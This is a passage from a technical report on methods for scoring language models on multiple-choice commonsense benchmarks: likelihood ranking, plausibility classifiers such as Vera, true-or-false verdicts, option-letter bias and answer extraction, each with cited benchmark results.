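In multiple choice, this dilution matters less when the options are nearly identical. If two 20-token PIQA solutions differ in one word, that word still determines which scores higher, because the other words score about the same in both. In a 41-token HellaSwag ending, however, an absurd word that lowers the total score by 4 units lowers the average by only about 0.1. Slightly less predictable wording throughout the other ending could cancel that out.

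LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. It is meant for long documents, and commonsense questions are usually too short for this weighting to matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on short reasoning texts with Gemma 3 4B. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with the results of different reasoning strategies, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

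Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, weight tokens by meaning instead. Their method estimates whether an answer that a model has written is likely to be correct. In an answer such as "Mars is known as the Red Planet", they want "Mars" to count most. For an answer of L tokens, the weight of token i is:

wᵢ = 1/(2L) + uᵢ/2

Here uᵢ is the token's importance, and the importances sum to 1. A separate model estimates them from how much hiding a phrase reduces the answer's correctness. The final score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, each multiplied by the token's importance. *LUMOS* still uses this formula in 2026.

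The formula would not help enough to change the winning answer to the pig question. Half of the total weight is always spread evenly, so even if all the importance goes to "river", the weights are 0.25 for "the" and 0.75 for "river". "The river" then scores −3.875 and still narrowly beats "mud", at −4.0. If the method treats "the river" as one phrase, both tokens get equal importance and the score is the plain average again.

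Wang and colleagues tested token selection directly on commonsense questions. Their models produce grammatical markers between the words, such as a tag that opens a verb phrase. The evaluator can count the markers' probabilities or use the markers only as context. Leaving them out of the summed score raised one 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over eight tests from 51.5% to 53.7%. This changed 7.5% of the model's choices from wrong to right and 5.3% from right to wrong. A second model, with more markers per phrase, gained only 0.6 points on average, which could be chance, and lost 1.3 points on WinoGrande.

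## Trained plausibility scorers and true-or-false judgments

An evaluator can have a model rate each answer as a whole instead of choosing which tokens to count. The rating can come from a small network trained on labeled answers, or from asking a generative model whether the answer is true. The model rates each option separately, and the highest-rated option counts as its answer. As with a replaced-token model, a high score for one wording does not lower the score of another.

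### What the labels teach

In a fine-tuned classifier, like the one Sap and colleagues built for Social IQa, the added scoring layer produces meaningless scores until it has trained on the benchmark's questions, so nobody can measure what the classifier knew beforehand. From the labels, the classifier may learn facts, the kind of answer the benchmark counts as right, or stylistic clues to the wrong answers. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues compared three ways of adapting models to commonsense tests. Fine-tuned models were the most accurate because they learned both the content and the structure of the task, but they also overfit.

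If the labels mostly taught common sense, a classifier trained on one benchmark should do well on another. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, trained a RoBERTa system on each of five benchmarks in turn and tested every version on all five. Two of the benchmarks have not come up earlier in this report. In aNLI, the model chooses which of two events best explains a pair of observations, and CycIC has general questions with five options. The last column below gives the average share of the margin over chance that remains when the training data comes from a different benchmark.

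| Test | Chance | Trained on this test | Trained on another test | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 75.6% | 62.8% to 70.2% | 70% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 83.5% | 49.0% to 61.1% | 54% |
| aNLI | 50% | 81.9% | 62.8% to 68.8% | 53% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 76.9% | 49.3% to 53.1% | 41% |
| CycIC | 20% | 81.1% | 35.1% to 50.8% | 36% |

Kejriwal and Shen report the loss as a share of the original accuracy, which makes it look smaller on two-option tests because guessing still scores 50%. Even a PIQA classifier reduced to guessing would lose only 34% by that measure. The average loss is 18% for aNLI and 32% for HellaSwag, but on both tests the classifiers keep just over half of their original margin over chance.

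PIQA transfers best by either measure, possibly because a general preference for plausible text is enough to answer many of its questions correctly, as its high answer-only baseline suggests. Kejriwal and Shen suspected that some options might be easier to choose regardless of the question, but left testing this to later work.

Training on a different benchmark doesn't always help. On HellaSwag, the four versions trained elsewhere average 56.7%, while Tamborrino and colleagues got 58.8% from RoBERTa using likelihood without fine-tuning. On Social IQa, the same four versions average 51.2%, about 10 points above the best RoBERTa perplexity result from Peng and colleagues. Training on Social IQa's own training questions adds another 26 points. These comparisons are rough because the RoBERTa systems differ, but they suggest that much of a fine-tuned score is specific to the benchmark.

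### A general plausibility model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, trained a model of the same name to rate the plausibility of any commonsense statement from 0 to 1. The training data had about 7 million statements, most of them from two knowledge bases. For these, the researchers made false statements by replacing the subject of a true one with random subjects. About 400,000 other statements came from 19 question-answering datasets. A program merged each question and option into a declarative sentence, labeled true only if the option was correct. For nine of the datasets, the researchers also had a small language model generate 50 answers per question, and they added the three least probable as false statements.

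The main version of Vera uses the 5-billion-parameter encoder of T5, a pretrained language model. A linear layer turns the encoder's vector for the end of the statement into a number z, and the score is s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_binary + L_choice + 0.1 × L_contrast

L_binary = −log s for a true statement, −log(1 − s) for a false one

L_choice = −log [exp(z_true) / Σ exp(z)], summing over the options of one question

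The contrastive loss makes the vectors of statements with the same label more similar and those of statements with different labels less similar.

The choice loss trains Vera to rank statements, and the binary loss trains it to judge each one true or false. Suppose Vera gives the broken-toe statement with the hammer a z of 2 and the one with the sock a z of 1. The scores are 0.88 and 0.73, so Vera ranks the hammer statement first and the choice loss is only 0.31. But the binary loss for the sock statement is 1.31, because Vera rates a false statement as probably true. Adding 3 to both values of z would leave the choice loss unchanged but raise the sock statement's binary loss to 4.02. When Liu and colleagues removed the losses one at a time, the choice loss mattered most on multiple-choice tests and the binary loss on yes-or-no tests.

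### Vera and likelihood ranking

The same paper scores GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-002) in two ways. One ranks the statements by perplexity, and the other asks whether each statement is correct and compares the scores of "Yes" and "No". These are results on some of the tests whose training questions Vera had learned from:

| Test | GPT-3.5, perplexity | GPT-3.5, yes or no | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
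| OpenBookQA | 45.2% | 74.2% | 83.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.2% | 68.9% | 78.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 70.1% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Social IQa | 51.2% | 65.3% | 80.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.9% | 66.9% | 78.0% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| WinoGrande | 71.4% | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| Average of 16 tests | 66.0% | 76.3% | 86.6% |

Vera leads partly because it was trained on these benchmarks. The two GPT-3.5 columns are a fairer comparison, and there yes-or-no scoring is more accurate on 14 of the 16 tests. However, the researchers picked the best of several yes-or-no prompts and tried only one likelihood score. A better likelihood score might close much of the 29-point gap on OpenBookQA, because the prior correction had raised GPT-3's accuracy on that test by almost 25 points over the sum.

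On benchmarks it had not trained on, Vera averaged 81.7% over five tests similar to its training data and 83.4% over seven less similar ones. GPT-3.5 got 71.0% and 78.9% with yes-or-no scoring. Liu and colleagues didn't report likelihood ranking on these tests, but the results that Holtzman and colleagues got from the largest GPT-3 give a rough idea:

| Test | GPT-3, best likelihood score | GPT-3.5, yes or no | Vera |
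|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 89.2% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| Story Cloze | 84.0% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| HellaSwag | 77.2% | 70.4% | 85.9% |

Vera leads on all three with a small fraction of GPT-3's parameters. Its HellaSwag score should be read with some caution, because the test's wrong endings and some of the false answers in Vera's training data were both machine-written. Those training answers helped most on the tests Vera hadn't trained on. Vera may therefore have learned to recognize machine writing as well as implausible events.

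A plausibility score still depends on wording. Liu and colleagues warn that Vera is not very robust to paraphrases and negation. Vera gave 0.86 to the false claim that a lunar eclipse can come the day after a solar one, and 0.48 to the correct statement that this is impossible.

Vera's advantage shrinks when several answers are good to different degrees. In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each method's ranking of answers matched human data. On 55 open questions from the test by Cheng and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.48 for Mistral 7B's likelihoods, 0.46 for Vera and 0.32 for a ranking that Mistral wrote out. On the typical colors of objects, it was 0.59 for Vera, 0.51 for Mistral's likelihoods and 0.47 for its written ranking. With Qwen2 7B, the written ranking did better than likelihood on colors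 (0.57 against 0.50) but much worse on the open questions (0.29 against 0.45).

### Asking whether an answer is true

A generative model can give a verdict without a new layer or extra training. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show a model a question and one proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They read off the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). If a little probability goes to other texts, the evaluator can divide by the total for the two labels:

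P(True) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)] = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = log p(A) − log p(B)

The evaluator repeats this for each option and picks the one with the highest P(True). The scored text is the same for every option, as it is when an evaluator scores only the question's words, so an option's length and rarity can affect the score only through the prompt.

To test the method, Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and one random wrong answer from each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Among answers it gave a P(True) of about 70%, for example, about 70% were correct. It had more trouble judging answers it had written itself, for which P(True) was often close to 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples.

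A model's yes-or-no answer can differ sharply from its likelihood score. *RankAlign* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B prefers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals. But after "A poodle is a kind of", the model gives "mammal" a lower probability than it gives the correct word in many other examples where it strongly prefers "Yes". The likely reason is surface form competition, since "dog" is a more natural ending.

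Log probabilities are sometimes a better measure than verdicts. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024), they separated plausible sentences from implausible ones more reliably than direct questions did, for both base and instruction-tuned models. Every model tested in *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) gave plausible sentences a higher probability than minimally different implausible ones. Comparing nearly identical sentences removes most of the differences in length and wording that distort likelihood rankings. Benchmark options often differ much more, which may explain why verdicts did better in the GPT-3.5 comparison.

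### When a model leans towards "yes"

Suppose a model has a fixed bias b towards "True", so that every z becomes z + b. If the unbiased values in the broken-toe item are +1 for the hammer and −1 for the sock, and b is 2, the biased values are 3 and 1, which give a P(True) of 0.95 and 0.73. The hammer still ranks first, because adding the same amount to every option can't change the ranking, but the model now labels both answers true.

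A fixed bias therefore matters little when the evaluator compares probabilities, but it matters a lot when only the written verdict is available. Liu and colleagues could not get probabilities from ChatGPT or GPT-4, so they scored "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0 and added a little random noise to break ties. A model that accepts the right answer and one wrong answer has a 50% chance of credit under this method. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored 43% this way, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 66.9% with probabilities. The researchers warn that their method may underestimate the newer models.

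A bias that varies between options is more serious, because it can change the ranking, and subtracting the same constant from every score would not correct it. If the model favored familiar-sounding answers and gave the sock an extra 2.5, the sock would win with 3.5 against 3.

Models can also be biased toward answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five instruction-tuned models the same questions with two named choices and in yes-or-no form. In English, the yes-or-no form produced 31% to 203% more answers on the "no" side. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. The bias's effect on accuracy depended on whether a model had been accepting too many wrong answers or rejecting too many right ones. All the texts were legal documents, so the size of the bias may differ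 for everyday questions.

### Two questions to the same model

In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of query on the base models LLaMA 7B and 13B. For the generative score, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator ranks them by the probability of their text, with a prior correction on every test except MMLU. For the discriminative score, the model judges whether each option is correct. Their method, equilibrium ranking, combines the two scores. Their tests include RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school English exams, and HHH, where the correct answer is the more helpful, honest or harmless reply.

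| Test | 7B: generative | 7B: discriminative | 7B: combined | 13B: generative | 13B: discriminative | 13B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 68.2% | 52.5% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.3% | 42.7% | 58.3% | 51.9% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE, middle school | 57.7% | 51.5% | 63.5% | 60.1% | 58.3% | 68.6% |
| RACE, high school | 46.4% | 46.0% | 56.4% | 47.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
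| MMLU | 30.4% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| HHH | 59.3% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 60.2% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

The generative score does better in seven of the 12 comparisons and the discriminative score in five. The generative score does better in all four comparisons on ARC, the closest of these tests to commonsense reasoning. The GPT-3.5 result on ARC was the reverse, but LLaMA is a smaller base model, and its generative prompt included the options.

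Equilibrium ranking treats the two queries as players in a game. A generator receives the word "correct" or "incorrect" and picks an option to match, and a discriminator sees the option and guesses the word. Both earn a point if the guess is right. They could succeed with a useless code, such as always using a wrong city to mean "correct", so the method penalizes each player for moving away from the model's original probabilities. After 5,000 rounds of adjustment, which don't change the model's weights, the options that both players rate as correct rank highest.

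Much of the improvement doesn't require the game. The generator starts from a score that compares each option's probability after "Answer:" with its probability after "Incorrect Answer:". This amounts to ranking by:

log p(y | x, "Answer:") − log p(y | x, "Incorrect Answer:")

As in the prior-corrected score, most of the effect of a rare wording cancels out. With LLaMA 7B, this comparison alone scores 56.5% on ARC-Challenge, 9.2 points above the generative score, while equilibrium ranking gains 11 points. On ARC-Easy, the comparison accounts for 1.3 of the 3.3 points that equilibrium ranking gains.

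*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) instead trains the model so that its generation scores agree with its own yes-or-no verdicts. For one example instruction-following prompt, the original log probability ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance. After training, the corrected score did so 91% of the time.

### When none of the options is right

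Ranking options by likelihood always puts one first, even when a model that judged each option separately would reject them all. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. The task is to work out what must follow from two premises, such as that all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, so it tests deduction rather than common sense. The researchers chose terms without obvious associations so that world knowledge would not help. Of the 64 types of syllogism, 27 have a valid conclusion, and for the other 37 the right response is "nothing follows".

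The researchers tried three methods with Google's PaLM 2 models. In one, the model reasoned in writing and named a conclusion. In another, they ranked all nine responses (eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows") by a prior-corrected score. In the third, the model judged each of the eight conclusions "valid" or "invalid", and the researchers recorded "nothing follows" if none had more than a 50% probability of being valid. They corrected this probability for how common the words "valid" and "invalid" are by themselves, which reduces a fixed bias towards either word.

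Written reasoning was the most accurate method on the 27 types with a valid conclusion. On the other 37, its accuracy was almost 0% because the models hardly ever wrote "nothing follows". Separate verdicts did much better on those 37. Ranking the nine responses was substantially worse than both methods. The separate-verdict score on the 37 types is hard to interpret alone, since a model that called every conclusion invalid would get all 37 right and the other 27 wrong.

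The same issue affects commonsense tests with a "None of the above" option, such as Cosmos QA. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU questions with that phrase, accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose it too rarely. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) still finds a marked drop in accuracy with such options. Judging each answer separately avoids the phrase but requires a cutoff, and a bias towards "yes" or "no" can move every score across that cutoff without changing their ranking.

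### Model judges that choose an option

A second model can also judge a written answer by deciding which fixed option it matches. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compares a language model in this role with a semantic similarity measure, with and without the options in the prompt for the written answer. When the options were hidden, accuracy dropped sharply with the similarity measure but usually stayed about the same with the language model. Except for Qwen, showing the options restored most of the similarity measure's accuracy, probably because the written answers then used wording closer to the options. A language-model judge might therefore also make better use of the many reasonable answers to which semantic voting gives almost no weight.

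## Showing all the options and asking for a choice

A model that judges each answer separately may accept two of them or reject them all. If the prompt lists every option, the model can compare them, as people do on a multiple-choice test. The evaluator then reads the choice either from the probabilities of the option letters (label scoring) or from the text the model writes (prompted selection).

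### From a list of options to an answer

Take the CommonsenseQA question about where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup. For label scoring, the prompt contains the question, the five options marked A to E, and a last line that reads "Answer:". The evaluator runs this prompt through the model once, looks up the log probability of each letter as the next token, and picks the letter d with the highest value of:

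log p(d | question, all the options)

If the model picks the letter A and "waterfall" is the option labeled A, its answer counts as "waterfall". This takes one pass through the model, while likelihood ranking takes one for each option. Every letter is a single token, so there is no length to correct for. Different wordings of an answer no longer compete, since the model only has to produce the answer's letter. An option such as "None of the above" also makes sense, because the model sees the other options.

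Prompted selection uses nearly the same prompt as label scoring, often with an instruction to reply with a single letter. The evaluator usually sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model write its most probable token at every step, and a program searches the reply for the choice. Unlike label scoring, prompted selection lets the model reason before it answers.

A model that sees all the options can answer by elimination. It can choose "waterfall" by ruling out "bridge", "valley", "pebble" and "mountain", even if it is uncertain about "waterfall" itself. But it also has to match each letter to its option and answer in the expected form. OPT 30B, for example, learned to answer with a letter, but its accuracy was still about chance.

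### Letter bias

The order of the options can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the right answers in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA 30B, a base model from Meta, scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A, and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat LLaMA 30B by 14 points in the original order but trailed it by 3 when the right answers were all at A.

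A model could favor option A because of its letter or because it comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues ran one test with the letters shuffled (for example, B, D, A, C from top to bottom) and another with no letters. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The letter therefore mattered more than the position for this model, and for most of the other 19. Position bias was less regular, and in Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the overall bias on MMLU and ARC.

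An evaluator can cancel these preferences by asking each question several times, so that every option appears once with every letter, and averaging the probabilities. Here is the broken-toe item with invented numbers from a model that leans towards A:

| Order of the alternatives | P(A) | P(B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hole in his sock, B: dropped a hammer | 0.60 | 0.40 | Sock |
| A: dropped a hammer, B: hole in his sock | 0.90 | 0.10 | Hammer |

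The hammer's average is (0.40 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.65, so the averaged answer is right.

Asking every question five times is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper correction, PriDe. It treats each letter's probability as the product of a fixed preference for the letter and a belief about the option beside it:

p(letter | question, options) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option)

Averaging a letter's log probability over all the orders leaves only the prior for that letter, because every option appears next to it once. In the example, the averages are −0.31 for A and −1.61 for B, which correspond to priors of 0.79 and 0.21. Dividing the first row's probabilities by these priors and rescaling gives 0.29 for the sock and 0.71 for the hammer. PriDe estimates the priors from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies them to the rest.

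PriDe corrects the scores of option letters for the model's prior. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that such a correction lowered accuracy on lettered options, but they estimated the prior from a short prompt that listed no options. PriDe estimates it from real questions in the same format. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the average accuracy of the 20 models by 1.7 points when the prompt contained no solved examples.

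Averaging over all five orders of the options raised accuracy by 7.9 points. Much of that larger gain may come from removing errors that change with the order, rather than from correcting a fixed bias toward one letter. Weak models gained most. Llama 2 7B rose from 31.9% to 56.0%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%.

### Familiar wrong answers

The length and word frequency of the options no longer enter into the score, but the model still reads the options and may favor a familiar name. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept factual questions and their right answers fixed and varied how famous the wrong answers were, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% when the right answer was the most famous option and 58.7% when it was the least famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.6% and 55.4%.

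Some smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B (44.9% and 45.5%), showed no such loss. Abdallah and colleagues nevertheless infer a strong bias in all 22 of their open models, mainly from an average correlation of −0.86 between being right and choosing a famous option. But they calculated this on questions where the right answer was always the least famous of the four, so every mistake was a more famous option, and even random guessing would produce a strongly negative correlation. The changes in accuracy are better evidence, and they suggest an effect of several points in some models and none in others. The questions are about facts such as who someone's mother was, so the effect on commonsense questions may differ.

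### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

At a temperature of 0, the model writes its most probable token, so label scoring and prompted selection must agree whenever the reply begins with an option letter. They can differ when the reply begins with something else. For example, an instruction-tuned model may open with "Sure!", and label scoring then compares the small probabilities of the letters at a position where the model was not going to write a letter.

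*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often this changes the choice on MMLU, using a prompt that asked for only a single letter. The figures for Gemma come from *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024), a companion paper by the same group.

| Instruction-tuned model | Choices that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
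| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Comparing accuracies can miss most of the disagreement between the two methods. Llama 2 7B gives different answers under the two methods on more than half the questions, but its accuracies are only 6 points apart. On many of these questions, either both answers are wrong or one method's correct answer is offset by the other method's correct answer to a different question.

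Some of the mismatch arises because Llama 2 begins its replies with a space and Gemma often repeats "Answer:" first. When the researchers read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, the letter scores became slightly more stable but were still less stable than the written answers. They tested stability by shuffling the options and measuring the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 2 if it spreads its picks evenly over four. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 when measured by first token and 0.56 when measured by written answer. For Mistral, which nearly always starts its reply with the letter, it was 0.52 by both methods.

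Newer models can be just as fixed in how they begin. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined this on mathematics problems, where the first token is not an answer. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995, but forcing it to start with other tokens hardly changed how often it reached the right result, so its choice of opening was mostly stylistic.

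The prompt's wording can also shift the first token. On opinion questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample format that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token method then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

Written answers are usually closer to what a user would see, but they include refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero there, while the first-token method still counted some of its choices as correct. Evaluators could reasonably prefer either score, depending on whether they want to measure what the model knows or how it behaves.

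### Finding the choice in the reply

Prompted selection needs a rule for matching each reply to an option, and a poor rule can lower the measured score more than a weak model does. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared several methods on hand-labeled replies to opinion questions. Simple string matching identified the choice in 55% of replies. Mistral 7B identified it in 35% when prompted without examples, and in 99% after training on 1,000 labeled replies.

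A model's score also depends on how the evaluator handles unreadable replies. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and if both fail it picks an option at random. Suppose a program can read 80% of a model's replies, and 90% of those are right. If the evaluator marks the unreadable replies wrong, the model scores 72%. If the program guesses at random for them, the expected score is 74% with ten options, 76% with five and 82% with two, as on COPA.

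*ABCD* (2026) replaces that guess by comparing the last sentence of the reply with the options by similarity of meaning. It chooses at random only when a model gives no answer at all. For HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first applies a series of patterns to the reply and then asks GPT-4o mini for the letter, giving GPT-4o mini's answer priority. Used alone, the patterns as printed would misread "The correct answer is B", because they accept the first letter of an ordinary word as a choice.

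Extraction matters more when a model reasons at length, because the model may mention several answer letters before settling on one. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that the scores of reasoning models depend strongly on the extraction rule. It proposes having the model restate its answer in a simpler form after reasoning, so that the evaluator can read either a short text or the probabilities of the choices.

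Every rule for extracting the answer can affect the score. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) find in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that the usual evaluation methods often underestimate models, and that language models used as extractors make systematic errors too. They also describe a trade-off between strict format instructions, which make the answer easier to find, and free writing, which leaves the model more room to reason.

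### Three tests of the same social knowledge

Asking for a choice can also miss knowledge that a probability test detects. In *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues tested five models on everyday social relations in three ways. One item pairs the statement "Aalok and Ben are friends" with two contexts, "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben".

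In the choice test, the model saw both contexts and the statement and had to answer "1" or "2". In the rating test, it saw one context with the statement and rated how much sense they made from 1 to 5, and the context with the higher rating counted as the model's choice. In the third test, the researchers added up the log probabilities of the statement's tokens after each context. Each of the 175 items also had the opposite statement, that the two are enemies, which made 350 comparisons. Guessing would get half of them right.

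| Model | Choice | Rating | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 53% | 50% | 72% |
| MPT 7B | 49% | 50% | 79% |
| MPT 7B, tuned for chat | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| MPT 30B | 49% | 51% | 82% |
| MPT 30B, tuned for chat | 51% | 64% | 83% |

The same models that separate friends from enemies about 80% of the time by log probability appear unable to do so when asked to choose between two contexts, because they nearly always pick the same one. MPT 7B picked context 1 in 346 of the 350 comparisons, and the chat version of MPT 30B did so in 336. Each context was right about half the time, so a model that nearly always answers "1" will score about 50% even if it can separate friends from enemies. The researchers had restricted the output to the two valid digits, so errors in extracting the answers can't explain the result.

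People gave matching answers in the choice and rating tests 96% of the time. MPT 7B's answers matched 83% of the time, but mostly because it favored context 1 in both tests.

The design gives log probabilities an advantage because the scored statement is identical after both contexts, as in COPA Flipped, so its wording can't favor either context. Log probabilities would probably have been less accurate at ranking differently worded options. Ivanova and colleagues also gave the models the instructions written for people, and they expect prompts designed for each model to improve the results drastically.

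In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models' linguistic knowledge and found that their answers to questions about language were less accurate than their probabilities. The two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model that fails such a prompt may therefore still have the knowledge. Kauf found a similar advantage for log probabilities when judging plausible and implausible sentences. These results don't rule out that larger or better-tuned models could do much better by prompting than by likelihood.

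### Ninety-five models, two ways of testing

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 95 open causal models, 45 base and 50 instruction-tuned, with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. The 88,910 questions come from ten datasets. CommonsenseQA and a related multilingual test, mCSQA, supply 27% of them, and most of the others cover science, health or exam subjects.

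For statement ranking, the researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, turn each question and option into a declarative sentence. For example, a question about clouds became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. They dropped any question for which gpt-oss-20b returned the wrong number of sentences. They then computed each model's perplexity on every sentence separately and counted the sentence with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

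For prompted selection, the prompt contained the options and an instruction to output only the letter of the right one. The model could write up to 15 tokens at a temperature of 0, too few to write out any reasoning. A program accepted either the letter or the option's text, and counted a reply with more than one answer as an error.

Accuracy from ranking statements improved slowly with model size and then leveled off, and instruction tuning hardly affected it. Accuracy from prompted selection rose steeply, roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Small models often did much worse when prompted than when ranking statements, but large models did far better when prompted. Prompted accuracy also varied much more between models of similar size.

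Prompting overtakes statement ranking at a smaller model size for tuned models than for base models. Bondielli and colleagues plot these crossovers but do not state the sizes. On SciQ, a set of science questions, statement ranking already gets 65% to 85%, so a model has to be larger than on OpenBookQA before prompting scores higher. Across the individual datasets, including CommonsenseQA, accuracy generally grows slowly with model size under statement ranking and steeply under prompting.

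The finding agrees with the results for the weakest models in *OLMES*, which also did better on ARC-Challenge when scored by likelihood than when asked to choose a letter. It also means that the scoring method can make the benefit of model size or tuning look large or small on the same questions.

### Whether the options are shown

Statement ranking uses probabilities and doesn't show the model the other options, while prompted selection shows all the options and uses the model's written answer. A control experiment by Bondielli and colleagues helps to separate the effect of showing the options from the effect of using written answers. They tested 51 models with 0.135 to 67 billion parameters, putting the question and all the options in the prompt and scoring each option by its perplexity as a continuation.

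Accuracy under this likelihood score rose with model size at a similar rate to accuracy under prompted selection, and a test found no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). Across models, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.54. Reading probabilities therefore doesn't make the curve flat, because accuracy under likelihood ranking can also rise steeply if the model sees the options.

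| | Other options hidden | All options shown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Statement ranking: slow rise | Likelihood of each option: steep rise |
| Written text | Free answers: not tested | Prompted selection: steep rise |

By itself, the control is not decisive. A test can miss a real difference in slope when accuracies vary widely, and any two scores that rise with model size will show some correlation. But results from Zheng and colleagues support the same conclusion on CommonsenseQA. In their version without letters, the options were still in the prompt, and the researchers ranked the options' text by length-normalized likelihood. These are accuracies with five solved examples:

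| Model | Label scoring | Likelihood of the option's text, options shown |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 42.3% | 49.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 62.3% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA 30B | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 76.2% | 77.9% |

Both columns rise by about 30 points. Without solved examples, ranking the text was on average 7 points less accurate than label scoring across the 20 models, but LLaMA's accuracy with text ranking still rose from 26.6% to 56.9%. The model can compare the options in both cases, and the choice between letters and text matters less than model size.

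The cell for free answers is harder to fill, but *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) provides some evidence. The study followed eight base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through training. On TriviaQA, a factual quiz, the models wrote answers, and were separately scored on whether they gave the right answer a higher likelihood than three plausible wrong ones, without seeing the options. Over the course of training, the two accuracies had an average correlation of 0.87, and the rankings of the models by each accuracy had a correlation of 0.90. So probabilities and written answers can give similar results when the options are hidden, as they can when the options are shown. But the study includes no large or tuned models, and both scores would tend to rise during training anyway.

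Asking a model a direct question can get a better answer even when the model sees no other options to compare. In the GPT-3.5 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the model saw one statement at a time in both conditions, and asking whether the statement was correct worked better than ranking statements by perplexity.

### Does tuning improve knowledge or its use?

Bondielli and colleagues interpret their results as a difference between the probabilities a model assigns and how well it can use them to choose an answer. In their view, instruction tuning mainly improves the step from probabilities to an answer, which they call an interface, and has less effect on the probabilities learned in pretraining.

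Zheng and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of Llama 2 on CommonsenseQA, with and without solved examples, so their results provide a separate check with label scoring.

| Llama 2 | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, five examples | Tuned, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
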